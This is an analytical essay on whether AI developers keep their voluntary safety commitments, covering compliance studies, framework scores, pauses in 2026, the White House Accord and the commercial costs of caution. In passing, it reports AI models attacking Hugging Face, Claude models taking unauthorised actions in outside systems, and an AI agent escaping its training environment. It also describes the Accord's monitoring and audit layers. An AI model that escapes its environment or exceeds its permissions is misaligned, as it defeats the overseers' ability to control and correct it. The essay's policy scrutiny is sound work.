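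A company that weakens a promise because of its rivals should then ask for a law. Anthropic did so four months after revising its policy, when it proposed mandatory testing with a power to block releases. OpenAI's record is worse. In March 2025 it asked the Trump administration for a purely voluntary federal scheme and protection from state laws, and a month later it warned that careless rivals might lead it to lower its safeguards.

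Max Tegmark, who runs the Future of Life Institute, blames the companies for the race they complain about. Atlas Daily reports that he told Axios "the race dynamic might not have escalated" if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. His criticism applies more to OpenAI, Google and Meta, which opposed SB 1047, than to Anthropic, which cautiously supported the bill.

### How companies kept earlier promises

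In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, which were to last until regulations covered the same issues. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. Two of the researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76 percent of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

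The average company met 53 percent of the indicators. Companies did worst at protecting model weights from theft, where eleven of the sixteen scored zero and the average was 17 percent. The paper also gives this average as 22.9 percent, which is impossible if eleven companies scored zero and none scored above 66.7 percent. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps promote them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing information with the government, because they had agreed to let its AI Safety Institute test their models.

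A low score may only mean that a company didn't disclose what it did. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything, and publishing details of their security could help thieves. A high score can also mislead, because the commitments were vague. Meta got credit for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse material. The study also can't separate what companies did because of the commitments from what they would have done anyway, so OpenAI's 83 percent doesn't show that it took on any new burden.

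In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) studied what companies promise, which is closer to what SB 53 enforces. They scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One of two researchers scored each criterion, and two others checked the results.

| Company | White House commitments met | Score for safety framework |
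|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% |
| Google | 77% | 20% (Google DeepMind) |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% |
| Meta | 67% | 21% |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% |
| xAI | Not a signatory | 16% |
| All companies studied | 53% (average) | 18% (median) |

The second set of scores is lower mainly because Stelling and colleagues deliberately held a young industry to the standards of industries that have managed deadly risks for decades. But a company that matched the highest score any company received on each criterion would have scored 54 percent, so most developers could have promised much more without inventing anything.

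The researchers found that most frameworks use phrases like "may consider" for important steps such as pausing development. Some companies had weakened their commitments without clearly explaining why. Several measured their risks relative to competitors, as OpenAI does, and the researchers warned that this could lower standards across the industry.

They also found that some developers had broken their promises. Six companies, including Mistral, agreed in Seoul in 2024 to publish a framework but never did. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, a document describing a model's abilities and test results, although its framework had committed it to sharing such results. xAI also removed specific danger thresholds that had been in its draft framework from the final version, which came out a month after Grok 4. Grok 4 exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of hacking ability. A careful developer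 could reasonably cite xAI as the kind of competitor that a common rule should bind.

The framework scores measure what companies wrote, so they can underrate a company with good practices and a short document, or overrate one that ignores its own well-written policy. SaferAI, which conducted the study, had also helped write the third-place framework, from the Emirati company G42. Another assessor, AI Lab Watch, looked at conduct beyond the frameworks and so gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta only 5 percent. The study scored Anthropic's policy before the company revised it in February 2026, so Anthropic's narrow first place may be out of date.

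### The pauses and delays of 2026

Developers accepted much larger costs in 2026, mostly after something had gone wrong.

| Date | What the company did | What came before |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error | Its models attacked Hugging Face in July |
| By 1 September | Anthropic paused some training and work on new product features | Claude models took unauthorised actions in outside systems |
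| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models | An AI agent escaped from its training environment |
| From September | Anthropic invited outside evaluators to work inside the company | A summer of incidents and an open letter from AI companies' staff |
| November | Anthropic delayed pre-training, the first stage of building a model, by at least six weeks | No specific incident, according to Amodei |
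| November | Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait before a new model helps to build the next | Same essay as the delay |

During its first pause, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams, and each team had to meet security criteria before its members could go back to their old jobs, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). That probably cost the company more than the pause itself, since those engineers weren't working on products it could sell.

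A pause after an accident is weaker evidence of sincerity than an unexpected one. After the Hugging Face attack, carrying on as before might have damaged trust in OpenAI by more than the time saved was worth. Fortune (2026) adds that both companies were reportedly preparing to go public at valuations of about a trillion dollars, which gave them a reason to reassure investors. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had also signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build a way to slow development.

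Anthropic's six-week delay of pretraining is better evidence. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the company acted "proactively" to improve its security and the alignment of its models. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that push the frontier forward to projects such as alignment.

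Anthropic was under pressure from its staff, though. VandeHei and Allen note that six days before Amodei's essay, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI thought their most powerful internal models could no longer be safely released, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. If Anthropic delayed partly to keep its worried employees, they were rewarding it for being careful, much as Amodei's "Race to the Top" predicts.

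Outsiders also can't tell how much the delay set Anthropic back. A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pre-training some models and planned to spend the next few weeks on later stages of training anyway. If so, its computers would have been doing useful work and the delay might have set it back very little. Another reader replied that someone inside would probably expose a fake delay. Anthropic could settle the question by publishing how it used its computers in those weeks, or by having its new outside evaluators, who Amodei says have started work, confirm it.

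The 14-day wait is shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require. If a developer takes 180 days to build each new model, a 14-day wait adds 8 percent to that time and a 90-day wait adds 50 percent. After 540 days, a developer that waited 90 days each time would have built two models, and a rival that never waited would have built three.

A company that believed the undercutting argument would do roughly what Anthropic has done, taking the precaution it can manage alone and asking for a law to require the rest. A company that wanted credit for a small sacrifice might do the same. But Anthropic is unlikely to have chosen 90 days because the rule would place no burden on it, since the rule would make it wait more than six times as long as it does now.

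### The White House Accord

The six companies that signed the White House Accord on 29 September 2026 were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's xAI, which the White House now lists under SpaceX. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes its four "layers of controls and audits":

1. Each company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and makes sure that they don't hack into systems in unintended ways.
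2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor.

The Accord originally had no deadlines, but in early December the companies agreed on some with a government task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards in place and "aim to hold" a meeting of the board committee.

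The Accord sets no deadline for auditors to finish, so a company could hire one on 31 December and receive its first report in 2029 without missing a deadline. As in Illinois, the auditor would check only what the company designed for itself, but the Illinois audits are compulsory and yearly. The Accord's advantage is speed, since the Illinois audits don't begin until 2028.

The Accord repeats some of the problems that Wang and colleagues found in the 2023 commitments. They recommended that future commitments be precise, suit the companies that make them, and let the public verify the results. The Accord suits its signatories better, because most of them build frontier models. But it doesn't define "robust" controls, and under its four layers the auditor reports to the company's own board, so citizens and competitors may know that a company has hired an auditor without ever learning what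 the auditor found.

The Accord falls well short as a substitute for the rules that Amodei and Lehane had requested that month. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign it, and a signatory can drop the audits without a fine. Mascellino reports that the companies agreed it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but that Trump called the Accord morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves.

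Politics helps explain why the president wanted an agreement, since Republicans faced midterm elections five weeks later. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73 percent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55 percent thought it would be good to slow AI development, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

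Anthropic and OpenAI were asking for shared limits again two months after the Accord. A company that supported rules only in general could have pointed to the Accord and stopped asking for a law. Meta had less reason to ask for more, since the Accord does not give any official the power to delay a model.

### Has care cost anyone business?

The companies often say that caution is expensive, but they have given little evidence that it loses them customers. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. But he didn't quantify the loss or name a customer who left, and neither did Altman and Brockman when they mentioned the cost of OpenAI's September pause. Fortune described the companies as trying to look careful without slowing down so much that customers would switch to a more capable model. That fear is plausible,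 but Fortune's description isn't evidence that customers have left.

The clearest loss followed a dispute in early 2026, when the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to lift its limits on military use of Claude, including for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Anthropic refused, and the government labelled it a supply-chain risk. Anthropic gave up business for a principle, but the laws it has asked for would not have prevented this loss, because they require tests, audits and disclosure and don't stop a rival from selling to the military on looser terms.

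The refusal also won customers. Within days, Anthropic's app topped Apple's download chart, according to Atlas Daily. Downloads of a free app are worth far less than a large defence contract, and many of the new users may have been curious about the news. Still, the episode shows that the public can reward a company for a visible and dramatic refusal, though few people would download an app because its developer spent three extra weeks testing it.

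Anthropic's success is the main counterexample to the idea that careful companies lose out to competitors. The company scored at or near the top of both studies, and by June 2026 it had reportedly filed to sell shares at a valuation close to $1 trillion, according to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). Two months earlier it had withheld Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, from the public because of its hacking abilities, and gave access only to selected organisations. That must have lost it some sales, but it evidently didn't deter investors, and it may even have advertised how powerful the model was. Tech Trenches reports that an unauthorised group got around the restriction on the day of the announcement by using a contractor's access.

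This success doesn't refute the undercutting argument, because Anthropic might have grown faster if it had been less careful. Its customers may also have chosen Claude for its coding ability and paid no attention to its safety policies. Similarly, OpenAI's high scores may be a result of its commercial success more than a cause of it, since the richest developers can best afford safety teams.

Anthropic's record weakens a simple version of the level-playing-field argument, in which a developer that spends noticeably more on safety than its rivals soon falls behind. Over several years, Anthropic has published frameworks, hired safety researchers and held back a model without falling behind. Precautions of this size have at least not been ruinous, so a company can't fairly claim that it needs a law before it can afford them.

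No leading developer is known to have paused development for six months while its rivals continued, and Anthropic's revised policy would not require it to stay paused once it had lost its lead. The belief that a long pause would ruin a company is therefore an inference about the race, though a plausible one when the leaders are only a few months apart.

OpenAI and Anthropic could provide better evidence than their speeches. They know how many customers reduced their spending during the August and September pauses, and whether those customers moved to a competitor. If, for example, a tenth of OpenAI's large customers had switched to Google during the September pause and stayed, a legislator could use that figure to estimate what a 90-day wait would cost a company that waited alone. If hardly any had left, the companies would have to explain why a longer pause would be different.
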